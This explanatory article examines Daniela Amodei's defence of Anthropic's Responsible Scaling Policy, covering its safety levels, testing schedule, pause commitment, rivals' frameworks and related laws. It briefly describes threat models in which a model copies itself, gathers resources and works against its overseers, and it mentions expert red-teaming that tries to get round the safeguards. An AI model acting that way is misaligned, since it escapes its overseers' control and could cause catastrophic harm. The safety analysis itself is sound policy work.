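# Daniela Amodei's advocacy for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

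## What did Anthropic promise in its 2023 policy?

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a set of rules that Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI system Claude, wrote for itself to limit the risk that its models cause a catastrophe. "Scaling" means making models more capable, chiefly by training them with more computing power and data. Anthropic's central promise was to stop scaling, or to hold back a finished model, if its safeguards fell behind. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, stressed that the company was adopting the rules unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, no company had published such a policy before. Anthropic released a rewritten third version in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

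Daniela Amodei, who has publicly defended the policy, is Anthropic's president and one of its seven co-founders. According to Cox's *Dispatch from Anthropic* (2026), she joined the payments company Stripe in 2013, working first as a recruiter and then in risk management, and moved in 2018 to OpenAI, where she became vice president of safety and policy. In 2021 she, her older brother Dario and five colleagues left to start Anthropic, with Dario as chief executive. In Stanford eCorner's *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI [Entire Talk]* (2024), a recording of her talk that February, Daniela said the two split their duties almost exactly as the CEO and president of a public company would. Dario thinks about research strategy and where the field will be in five years, while she looks after business and product and works with senior managers on growing the company. By October 2026 she also chaired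 the board of directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share sale.

The basic idea came from outside the company. Anthropic (2023) wrote version 1.0 "in the spirit of" a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. ARC Evals was the model-testing team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and is now a separate organisation called METR. A week after Anthropic's policy appeared, the team published its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023). Under such a policy, a developer names the abilities it cannot yet handle safely and tests its models for them. If a test finds one, the developer stops scaling or deploying until its protections are sufficient. The team hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium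 on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would halt only where tests found danger. METR acknowledged that this works only if the tests are accurate enough, and it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient in any case.

### The risks and the levels

Version 1.0 covered only catastrophic risks. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The company left bias, misinformation and privacy to its other work. It identified two ways a model could cause a catastrophe. One was misuse, such as somebody using a model to help build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. The other was autonomous action, in which a model copies itself, gathers resources and behaves in ways its designers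 never intended, without anyone wishing harm.

Anthropic also separated the danger of using a model from the danger of having one. A model that can explain how to make a weapon is dangerous even when nobody is using it, because somebody might steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Training the model to refuse harmful requests is little help against a thief, who can undo that training cheaply. So the policy required "containment measures", mostly security, before training went further, and "deployment measures" before anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, used the model.

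These measures had to be stricter for models with a higher AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic modelled the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, under which laboratories that handle more dangerous pathogens must take stricter precautions. The company noted that the analogy fails in one respect, because the pathogens at the top of the biosafety scale already exist, whereas nobody had yet built a model above ASL-2. It compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it". Anthropic therefore defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 straight away and promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

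| Level | What a model at this level can do | Main safeguards under version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that poses a risk of catastrophe; examples are a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but its help is too unreliable to matter or no better than a search engine's; Anthropic put Claude 2 here | Security against opportunistic thieves; tests for signs of ASL-3; rules on acceptable use, training to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse |
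| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat and that states could beat only at significant expense; expert attempts to break the safeguards; close monitoring of use, inside and outside the company |
| ASL-4 | Left open. Early guess: becomes the main source of risk in a field such as cyberattacks, can keep copying itself in the real world, or would massively boost a malicious AI programme | Left open. Early guess: security against states, external audits, and positive evidence that the model will not work against its overseers |

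The line between ASL-2 and ASL-3 mattered most in practice, and Anthropic defined it much more precisely for autonomy than for misuse. To test autonomy, the company drafted five sample tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, such as writing a simple computer worm that spreads to undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the warning threshold if it passed half the tasks. For misuse, a model crossed the line if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic set no numerical threshold for this and was still working out with biosecurity experts how to measure it. It called such evaluations "fundamentally difficult" and acknowledged disagreement about the threats themselves.

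Two details made the ASL-3 threshold stricter than it may look. A model met it if extra training costing less than 1% of the original training could give it the dangerous ability, so Anthropic could not cite a model's good behavior as proof of safety. The company also excluded other firms' language models from the baseline, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model would not make Anthropic's own model acceptable.

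For deployment, ASL-3 also required that world-class experts try and fail to get help from the model that would significantly enable a catastrophe, with all its protections switched on. They would probably spend many dozens of hours on each subject. In its announcement, Anthropic contrasted this requirement with merely promising to carry out such attacks, known as red-teaming. The company also promised to detect misuse automatically, keep records of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and promptly patch any newly found way around the safeguards.

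### When Anthropic had to test

A model's abilities grow during training, so Anthropic needed to notice when a model was approaching a capability threshold before it crossed it. The company promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is a measure of computing power that counts better training methods as extra hardware. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

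The company aimed to make the tests trigger early, with a safety buffer of six times. Suppose a model becomes truly dangerous at an effective compute of $C$. The tests should then trigger at about $C/6$. In the worst case a model comes in just under $C/6$ at one test and grows fourfold before the next, which brings it to

$$4 \times \frac{C}{6} = \frac{2}{3}C.$$

That is still below the dangerous level, with room to grow by another factor of 1.5 while the evaluators finish their work. This calculation works only if the tests reveal what the model can do. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on a generative model's capabilities, and promised to use close to its best techniques for eliciting them.

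### The pause commitment and its exceptions

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the corresponding level. Anthropic described this commitment to the British government as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. The "and/or" reflects the two kinds of safeguard. Anthropic had to stop training if the containment measures were missing, but if only the deployment measures were missing, it could keep training the model but not deploy it.

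The announcement presented the pause as temporary and as an incentive, because Anthropic reasoned that solving the safety problem would "unlock further scaling". But version 1.0 set no end date for a pause, which would last until Anthropic had built the missing safeguards. The company promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could sustain one.

The policy had one exception from the start. Anthropic said it could "envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in "a situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that imminent global catastrophe was likely unless it was stopped, in a case where AI itself would help with the defence. Anthropic would loosen the rules only in consultation with government authorities, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

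The emergency clause is narrow. A commercial rival that trained faster behind weaker safeguards would not obviously qualify. ARC Evals (now METR) suggested a wider exception, under which a developer might keep scaling if it judged the risk from other actors unacceptably high and had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic about the 2026 rewrite, says the policy always included language warning that key commitments might be dropped if other developers didn't make similar ones. That seems a generous reading of version 1.0, where the closest language is the emergency clause, which concerns imminent catastrophe rather than competitors who decline to make similar commitments.

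Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it did not need the Trust's consent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who choose a share of the directors that grows over time to a majority. This power over board seats gave the trustees' opinion some weight. The company had to write any change into the public document before acting on it. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental, but the board could change any part of the policy, including the pause commitment.

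Oversight was also internal. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, would report quarterly to the board and the Trust on how the company was carrying out the policy and where it was falling short. The policy mentioned external audits only in its early sketch of ASL-4.

### A worked example: help with a biological weapon

Suppose Anthropic is training a successor to Claude 2 under these rules. Effective compute has risen fourfold since the last test, so evaluators test the partly trained model, making sure that trained refusals don't hide its capabilities. They find that it can help someone make a biological weapon, well beyond what search engines and textbooks offer, but the ASL-3 safeguards are not ready.

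Anthropic first has to check its containment measures. Had the ASL-3 security been in place, the company could have switched it on and carried on training. Since it is not, training stops, and the company must analyse how dangerous the model is. Anthropic provided for three findings:

- **The test was too cautious**, and the model is nowhere near ASL-3. Anthropic must then write better tests and amend the policy through the board before training resumes.
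- **The model is close to ASL-3 but has not reached it.** Training stays stopped until the containment measures are in place. The company must secure the weights, restrict knowledge of its training techniques to staff who need it, and define ASL-4 along with the tests for its warning signs.
- **The model has already passed into ASL-3.** Anthropic must lock down access to the weights immediately. The chief executive, the head of information security and others meet to decide whether the danger merits deleting them. A detailed post-mortem follows, and then a change to the policy to make a repeat less likely.

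A model that gives real help, rather than showing early signs that it soon might, most naturally falls under the last of these. Version 1.0 does not specify when training may resume in that case, but its general rule against training ASL-3 models without ASL-3 containment still applies. Anthropic would also have to report the test results promptly to the board and the Trust. It had no explicit duty to tell the public or any government that it had stopped, since it promised to publish results only after deployment, and only "where possible".

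Suppose the company finishes the security work some months later and completes the training run. It still cannot release the model, or use it internally, until the deployment measures are ready. If the expert red team can still get seriously useful help with a weapon from the model, Anthropic cannot release it generally. It could at most give access to a small group of vetted users, such as cancer researchers who need the same biological knowledge, and only with sufficient oversight. Customers would still have the older Claude models throughout.

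If Anthropic discovered the ability only after release, it would have to stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. In a safety emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. Because the tests included a buffer, Anthropic expected that most such cases would not require withdrawing a model.

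## How has Daniela Amodei explained and defended the policy?

Daniela explained the policy at Stanford University in February 2024, and at greater length in a filmed conversation with her co-founders that December. In three long interviews in 2026, she answered similar questions about guardrails and about weighing safety against revenue, but didn't mention the policy.

### What Anthropic owes its investors

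During the Stanford talk, which Stanford eCorner recorded about five months after version 1.0 took effect, a student asked what Anthropic owed its investors when its mission was to make AI safe. Daniela said she often heard this question and described three protections for the mission.

She began by explaining that the founders had considered a nonprofit, a limited liability company and an ordinary corporation before choosing a public benefit corporation. Directors of this kind of for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The structure let the founders take investors' money while staying "somewhat legally protected from shareholder lawsuits". As an example, she said Anthropic would delay releasing "Claude 7", then several generations away, if it did not know that the model was as safe as it wanted. An ordinary corporation that did the same would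 run a bigger risk of trouble with its shareholders. She called the protection imperfect but nice to have.

She then turned to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members she said Anthropic had picked for their experience and influence in work for the public benefit. She ended with "something called a Responsible Scaling Plan", which she told the students anyone could read on the company's website. She said it set out how Anthropic would measure the risks of its models and what it would do if it feared that something it was about to release would cause harm.

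Public benefit status allows directors to hold a model back but doesn't require them to, and the Trust affects who the directors are. Only the policy stated in advance when Anthropic had to stop, and Daniela gave no example of that. She used her one concrete case, Claude 7, to illustrate the legal form, so the students heard that Anthropic was free to delay a model, but not that it had promised to. The standard in her example was also looser. Anthropic would wait if the model was not "as safe as we want it to be", while version 1.0 of the policy made the delay depend on what the model could do in tests and which safeguards were ready.

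She didn't mention training, though version 1.0 could require Anthropic to stop that too. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, was blunt about this side of the policy. In the institute's *Anthropic Loosens Safety Pledge to Compete With Its AI Peers*, she summed up the original pledge as saying that if Anthropic thought its tools' capabilities had outrun its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". That paraphrase is too strong, since a pause was meant to be temporary and did not always cover training, but it does make clear that the policy involved stopping.

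The pause commitment was unusually relevant to this student's question, and Anthropic had promised to be financially ready for a pause. A fuller answer would have explained that investors had put money into a company that might temporarily refuse to build the better model they were paying for. But it would be unfair to make too much of a few spoken sentences at the end of an answer about corporate structure, and saying "Plan" instead of "Policy" is a trivial slip.

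Daniela's other comments on safety in the talk were mostly about problems less severe than catastrophe. She wanted Claude to make fewer things up, which she said customers requested more than any other improvement in the model's quality. To illustrate the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, she described an early Claude that would not name the first US president and sent the user a link to a harm-prevention website. She said insurers, healthcare companies and law firms had adopted Claude early because they valued reliability.

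Version 1.0 of the policy covered none of this, though it may all be true. Customers will pay for fewer hallucinations because hallucinations are defects in the product they bought, but a stolen model or an engineered pathogen would mostly harm people who aren't Anthropic's customers. Customers' demand for reliability is therefore weak evidence that they, or the company's investors, would accept a pause.

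### A constitution for the company

Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, and that December it released a film in which its seven co-founders discussed the company's history and the policy's place in it. One of them, Tom Brown, compared the policy to the US Constitution, which he thought kept the country on course partly because ordinary Americans get angry when somebody violates it. He called the policy "the holy document for Anthropic" and said it was therefore worth revising many times to get it right.

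Daniela said she loved the analogy. Americans have courts, a president and two houses of Congress to make sure people follow the Constitution, and she said Anthropic was learning that its own document needed similar infrastructure. She credited Dario and others with the principles and described the operational work. The company would expect to see something at a given safety level, fail to see it, and then ask whether to change the policy so as to keep holding itself accountable. Anthropic had also just reorganised the staff responsible for the policy to make it clearer who was accountable for what.

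The comparison is awkward for Anthropic in one respect, because its board could rewrite version 1.0 without anyone else's consent. Congress cannot amend the Constitution by itself. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses and then three-quarters of the states, and in the meantime judges whom Congress cannot easily remove may strike down its laws. Daniela's remark about learning the lesson suggests that she saw the institutions as unfinished, but she didn't mention that a constitution is binding because the people it restrains can't rewrite it alone.

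Daniela Amodei's own main argument was that writing down Anthropic's aims let people inside and outside the company see what it was worried about. That made it harder to derail a decision by claiming that "safety" prevented the company from doing something or required it to. Suppose one employee wants to block a product because the model is sometimes rude, and another wants to ship a model that has just done alarmingly well on a test of biological knowledge. With a written list of dangers, a manager can tell the first employee that rudeness belongs to a different process, and tell the second that the launch has to wait. Dario Amodei added that a building where the fire alarm goes off every week is unsafe, because people will ignore the alarm when there is a fire.

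This is a good argument for having a written policy, but it doesn't depend on the policy being strict, since a company could also write very weak rules clearly.

Other founders spoke more directly about stopping than Daniela, whose remarks were mostly about making the policy work as part of running a company. Dario said the policy would block any part of the organisation that was out of line with the company's safety values. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's research into the inner workings of its models, defended the pause commitment itself. He said the policy gave every team a reason to care about safety, because without progress on safety "we're gonna block". He also thought the policy would help if Anthropic one day had to announce that it couldn't yet make a model safe, because the announcement would follow from evidence and a framework that people already knew, and would look less like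 a sudden alarm.

### The seatbelt and the threshold

Daniela also defended rewriting the policy in a different tone. She found the earlier text "overly technocratic and even a little bit adversarial", and said she spent much of her time thinking about how to build a system that people want to be part of. She wanted everyone at Anthropic, whatever their job, to be able to name the policy's main goals and say which safety level the company was at.

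She drew a comparison with a manufacturing plant, where a worker notices that a seatbelt doesn't connect properly and reports it. This requires the worker to know roughly what a correct seatbelt looks like, and the report to reach the leadership and the board. In her view, most failures of this kind happen because "the wires get crossed".

This is a plausible account of how organisations fail, and Amodei, who manages people for a living, is well placed to give it. A worrying test result is of little use if no one passes it on. Plain language could help, since a salesperson or an engineer who has never run a safety test may be the one who notices that a customer has got round a safeguard.

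But the factory worker has a settled standard for how the belt should fit, and Anthropic's staff often have no equivalent. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, pushed back a little on his colleagues' enthusiasm in the same conversation. He agreed that they had had good reasons to be excited about the policy beforehand, but said that in practice it had been surprisingly hard to work out the evaluations and thresholds, and that there was a wide range in which one did not know whether a model was safe.

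A model might help with some steps of making a weapon better than a textbook does but get other steps wrong. Under version 1.0, the question was whether access to the model would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe. An employee might understand that wording and still not know whether the model met that standard, and two experts who agreed on the test results could disagree about the answer. Better communication does not settle a case like this, because somebody still has to decide which way to err when the evidence is inconclusive.

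Kaplan's admission also weakens Daniela's claim about clarity. Rules stop people from arguing about the word "safety" only if they can tell whether the rules apply. In the wide range Kaplan described, they can't tell, so they argue about the word "substantially" instead.

A critic who transcribed parts of the film for an online AI safety forum was not convinced that the revision had made anyone more accountable. He acknowledged small gains: Anthropic had given the Responsible Scaling Officer more duties, arranged for internal critique and outside expert input on its assessments, and promised to maintain a public page with overviews of past reports. But he thought the new policy was mostly just more flexible. Daniela's remark about changing the rules to stay accountable slightly annoyed him because it implied that Anthropic had strengthened the policy at least once, and he couldn't think of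 an example.

He replied that he would agree with Dario's and Olah's arguments if the policy were stronger. He thought it was quite insufficient to prevent Anthropic's models from causing a catastrophe, especially while the company had not yet defined ASL-4. He also worried that the ASL-3 safeguards would be too weak for models near the top of that level, and doubted that the policy mattered to most employees as much as the founders suggested.

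The disagreement over flexibility is about whether a revision makes it easier or harder for outsiders to tell when Anthropic has broken its commitments. It gets easier if Anthropic replaces a badly designed test with a better one and says in advance what result would make it stop. Replacing a fixed requirement with a promise to use good judgement makes it harder, even if the judgement turns out to be sensible. Daniela's argument for revising the policy covers both kinds of change, and she gave no example that would show which she had in mind.

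Her claim about staff is easier to check. She thought most if not all employees could read the new text and find it reasonable. Another forum reader liked that goal but doubted such policies were concrete enough to achieve it, and proposed surveying employees. The survey would ask whether the policy contained specific thresholds that could make Anthropic stop scaling or deployment, what those thresholds were, and what the company would then have to do before continuing. If most employees could answer, that would be real support for Daniela's view, whereas finding the document reasonable would not, because people can approve of a text without knowing what it commits them to.

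### The same question in 2026

In January 2026, David Stiepleman of the investment firm Sixth Street interviewed Daniela for the firm's podcast. The introduction to the episode, *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, advertises a discussion of the company's "commitment to responsible scaling", but she did not bring up the policy. When Stiepleman asked whether it was time for guardrails that everybody would agree on, she talked about keeping a "human in the loop". She said a person should check an AI's work, especially in fields such as health and finance, and should be able to notice when a model goes in an unwanted direction. She did not yet have a recommendation for how this should work across the industry.

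Human checking is a rule for using a model that already exists, while the 2023 policy dealt with the earlier decision of whether to build or release the model. Human checking also offers little protection if the person doing the checking wants to use the model to make a weapon.

Elsewhere in the interview, she came close to giving a reason for the policy's regular tests. She said that models get smarter at a predictable rate with more computing power and data, but that Anthropic could not have predicted when Claude would cross a particular capability threshold. She was talking about a useful ability, Claude's new skill at carrying out tasks on a computer. Dangerous abilities may arrive just as unpredictably, so Anthropic needs to test for them rather than rely on forecasts.

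Stiepleman also asked whether Anthropic had ever jettisoned a principle, and Daniela did not think it had. She compared a company to a person who keeps the same values over 20 years but changes their mind about how to live by them. One of Anthropic's values is to "hold light and shade", meaning to keep both the promise and the danger of AI in view, and she said this looked very different once the company was serving the Fortune 500. She was speaking about values in general, a month before Anthropic published the third version of its policy. The comparison is too loose to defend any particular change, because a person who breaks a promise can also say that their thinking has evolved. A change has to be judged against what was promised.

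In an interview at Stanford's business school later that year, which McDowell (2026) introduces, MBA student Gintare Zukauskaite asked Daniela how Anthropic managed the tension between safety and revenue. The question was nearly the same as the one from 2024, and Daniela began with a familiar reply. She said safety and revenue conflicted less than people expected, because most of the company's revenue came from businesses, and no business wanted Claude to hallucinate more. Until recently, she said, safety and commerce had been completely aligned.

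She then qualified this, saying that models were now improving so rapidly that "the tension is about time". Anthropic did not fully understand how serious the risks were, she said, and sometimes needed longer to find out. She gave the example of Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos-class model because of what it could do in a cyberattack. Customers wanted the model, and she found it uncomfortable to refuse them. But she said it would be irresponsible to release it until Anthropic was confident that people had made all the necessary patches to software flaws that such a model could exploit.

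This was the Claude 7 scenario from 2024, now involving a real model. It also showed a conflict that her reliability argument had obscured, between customers' wishes and safety when a model poses the kind of serious danger to third parties that the policy was written for. Anthropic had to disappoint its customers, which she justified by the company's mission and by responsibility, never citing a rule that required it. The condition for release also differed from version 1.0, under which a dangerous model had to wait until Anthropic's own safeguards were good enough. This model was waiting for repairs to other organisations' software.

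Describing the conflict as one of time makes it sound temporary. That may be right for software, because an attack stops working once defenders fix the flaw it used. It's much less clear that waiting solves the problem of a model that can help design a pathogen, since nobody can protect the human body as quickly as they can fix software. Even for software, if each new model arrives sooner than the last and needs longer study, the delays start to overlap, and a company that only ever needs "a little more time" ends up having to slow its training as well. The pause commitment was meant for that situation, but Daniela spoke only of holding back a release.

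Another student at the same event asked about an AI bubble. Amodei replied that AI companies have to buy computing power far in advance, and that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are making a calculated bet that they will earn the money back. If revenue growth ever changed, she said, "there would be a problem". She did not connect this with safety, but large bills for future computing power might make it harder for a company to delay releasing its best model, regardless of how its president views the risks.

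She returned to the seatbelt theme in The Oprah Podcast's *The Co-Founders of Claude AI Tell Oprah About the Impact Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 interview with her and Dario. Oprah Winfrey asked whether they felt that others in Silicon Valley supported them in trying to get AI right. Daniela said that she and Dario held each other accountable, that all the founders were still at the company, and that employees could disagree with the leadership openly or anonymously. She called this "almost a kind of group accountability" and thought that it increased the chance that, if Anthropic began to stray, "we're at least going to know".

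Knowing is a modest standard, and probably the right one for internal dissent. Employees who object may alert the leadership to a mistake it would rather not make, but they have much less power over a decision it has thought about and wants to take. When Winfrey asked which earlier decisions had prepared the founders to refuse to drop limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, Daniela named the choice not to carry ads and the company's support for a California AI bill. She did not mention the policy or any time it had stopped a model.

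The clearest recent statements on pausing AI development come from Dario. He told Winfrey that nobody could stop the train but that it was possible to steer it. Good Morning America (2026) reported that in June 2026 he said "we should be willing to at least try" a pause, and that it would work only if all the relevant developers, including geopolitical adversaries, agreed to it and others could verify that they had complied. Under version 1.0 of the policy, by contrast, Anthropic would have stopped alone.

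Daniela did not discuss a pause in training or the February 2026 rewrite of the policy in either the business school interview or the conversation with Winfrey. She may have said more elsewhere. According to *Daniela Amodei*, an online index of her interviews, she "expressed concerns about scaling AI systems" when she and Dario spoke to the journalist Walter Isaacson that July. Those words are the index's summary, not hers, so they are weak evidence of her view on the promise to stop.

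## Did the policy become a model for other companies and for law?

Anthropic hopes to influence the industry through what it calls a "race to the top," in which a company that adopts careful practices and does well forces its competitors to match those practices. Daniela bases her case for this on customers and recruits. In December 2025 the journalist Steven Levy asked her whether the strategy was in jeopardy, since the Trump administration had openly played down safety. She replied that the race was "still quite effective" and that much of it was a market process (WIRED, *Teaching AI to Think Responsibly*, 2025).

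Daniela Amodei said about 300,000 businesses used Anthropic's products. She said they often chose Claude because the models were good, but also mentioned the company's commitment to safety. None had ever asked her for a less safe product, just as car buyers don't want a car that does badly in crash tests. She saw little reason for firms that had built their daily work around a model that hallucinates less to switch to a rival that scores worse. She thought Anthropic was in effect setting "minimum safety standards" for the market. Employees also pushed for safety, she said, because people want to know that their work won't accidentally hurt anyone.

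In January 2026 Daniela Amodei gave Sixth Street two examples of other companies adopting Anthropic's practices. Customers said they had picked Claude for its guardrails, so competitors had to offer guardrails too. Job candidates told other companies they would be keener to join if those companies had an interpretability team, which studies what happens inside a model, and the companies started such teams. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that when a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also concedes that this strategy works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

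The customer half of this argument, like her earlier remarks on reliability, applies much better to guardrails than to a scaling policy, because a buyer can hardly tell whether a developer would stop a training run. Recruitment is more promising, since a researcher can read a company's policy before accepting a job and may care about people who will never use Claude. But neither of Daniela's examples was the Responsible Scaling Policy.

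### Which companies followed, and when

The claim that rivals copied the policy comes from Dario Amodei. At a 2025 event at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, he said that "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months of the policy's release (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

The claim that other companies "all" followed within "a few months" is an exaggeration. OpenAI did, releasing the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind took eight months, publishing its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI took about seventeen months, until February 2025.

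The contents of the policies support him better. OpenAI graded its models' risk from low to critical in four areas, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It could release a model only if the risk, after safeguards, was medium or lower, and it could not develop a model further if the risk stayed critical. Anthropic's policy also limited both training and release. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" and planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic used the same three-month interval but a fourfold increase in compute.

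But the companies also shared advisers and pressures. ARC Evals, whose framework Anthropic credited, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as Claude. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to describe their safety policies under headings that included "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI announced in October 2023, only five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, that it was working on its own.

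The cluster in February 2025 is even easier to explain, because companies had promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris that February. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI rules, counts 20 signatories and suggests that the text was negotiated with the companies.

It's hard to separate these explanations using dates alone. If recruitment drove the spread, the companies competing hardest for the same researchers should have adopted policies first, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. But those companies were also deeply involved in the same research and government discussions, so we would expect much the same order under the rival explanation. Testimony from the people who wrote the other frameworks would be better evidence. Without it I can only guess, but the timing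 fits a modest version of Dario's claim, in which Anthropic's example hastened a kind of policy that was already developing and governments then brought in the remaining companies.

The promise to stop also spread to other companies, at least on paper. The Seoul signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company could set its own thresholds, so two signatories could keep the same promise while accepting very different risks.

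OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 version requires safeguards before the release of a model with "high" capability, and also during development if the capability is "critical". It allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges doing so. This exception is the reverse of a race to the top, because a competitor's weaker safeguards become a reason for OpenAI to loosen its own. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version calls for a review of the safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a critical level, and before some large internal deployments.

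### From company policy to law

Daniela has not presented company policies as sufficient. In Stanford eCorner's *Governing AI Collaboratively* (2024), a clip from her February 2024 talk, she rejected the idea of one company being the sole arbiter of what happens with AI. She said Anthropic's policy team worked with officials on rules "beyond the corporate level" and drew on civil society groups for expertise the company lacked.

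In January 2026, Daniela Amodei told Sixth Street that even companies acting together could not solve the problem without governments and civil society. She was answering a question about countries where few people use AI, and the issues she listed ranged from adoption to the technology's risks, so her remark was not a judgment on scaling policies in particular.

Daniela gave her fullest answer in the Stanford business school interview that McDowell introduces, when a student asked about the balance between regulation and innovation. She said companies had the information, because they saw every day how people tried to abuse their models, while regulators knew how to build a system that companies could follow and officials could enforce. She hoped the two would work "hand in hand" and leave companies room to try things, but feared that the subject had already become politicised.

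This division of labour is sensible, but it makes the regulator depend on the regulated company for facts. If only Anthropic knows what a model did in testing, officials can act only on violations that the company's disclosures reveal. Any such system therefore first needs disclosure requirements, and probably outside testers.

Dario was more specific about the policy's place in law. At the British summit in November 2023, he said such policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He hoped companies would refine the idea and governments would turn the best parts into testing and auditing regimes rather than copy Anthropic's text.

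Legislators have since adopted part of the prototype:

| Rules | Duty to publish and follow a safety framework | Outside evaluation | Duty to hold a model back |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Yes, for large developers | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used any | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Yes, for large developers | Optional, as in California | None in the final version |
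| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Yes, for companies that sign; the public may see only a summary | Expected for the riskiest models, with exceptions | Signatories go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable |

Under SB 53, a large developer must write down how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, publish the document and comply with it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework says it will stop training when a model passes a certain test, California can penalise it for carrying on after that point. If the framework says only that the company will "consider appropriate measures", the company can consider them and legally carry on. Enforcing these promises without specifying what they must contain gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and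 its reasons within 30 days.

New York came closer to requiring developers to hold back models. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. California had already had a similar dispute over SB 1047, a tougher bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. CSIS notes that SB 1047's requirement for developers to be able to shut models down completely was one of its most controversial provisions, and that none of the newer bills CSIS compared in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes such a requirement.

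The European code has the nearest equivalent to the pause commitment. Signatories must define levels of risk and proceed with developing or releasing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But each company proposes its own criteria, and signing is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it said the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. To comply with the law, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it described largely as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. Because the two documents are separate, California cannot automatically enforce a promise that appears only in the scaling policy.

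This is fairly good evidence for Dario's description of the policy as a "prototype", though it is again hard to show that the policy was the cause. CSIS describes a "coevolution" of companies and governments, in which heavier bills failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The part of the 2023 policy that burdened developers least passed most easily into law.

### The charge of regulatory capture

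David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear mongering" after Jack Clark, the co-founder who runs its policy work, gave a speech about AI's dangers. He also said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming startups. Regulatory capture means shaping public rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. An established company might welcome paperwork requirements that it can afford to meet but a small competitor can't.

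When Levy raised the accusation in the WIRED interview, Daniela said she would not call Anthropic's approach fear mongering and that its research and blog posts tried to be balanced. She said startups probably preferred Anthropic, and that it helped fuel innovation by selling them access to Claude. She said the company talked about risks so much because the world would get AI's benefits only if somebody made those risks manageable.

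She answered Sacks's criticisms about fear and startups, but not the one about regulatory capture. A company can be sincere about danger, sell useful tools to startups and still lobby for rules that suit it. She would have answered him better by pointing out that SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, not on the small companies Sacks said he was worried about.

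That defeats the simplest version of the charge, but critics can still say that Anthropic supports laws requiring what it already does, which burden it little. A company sincerely trying to turn its safety practices into an industry standard would do the same, so Anthropic's support for SB 53 doesn't show which motive it has. Its position on a rule that would really constrain it would be better evidence.

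### Anthropic's proposals for binding rules

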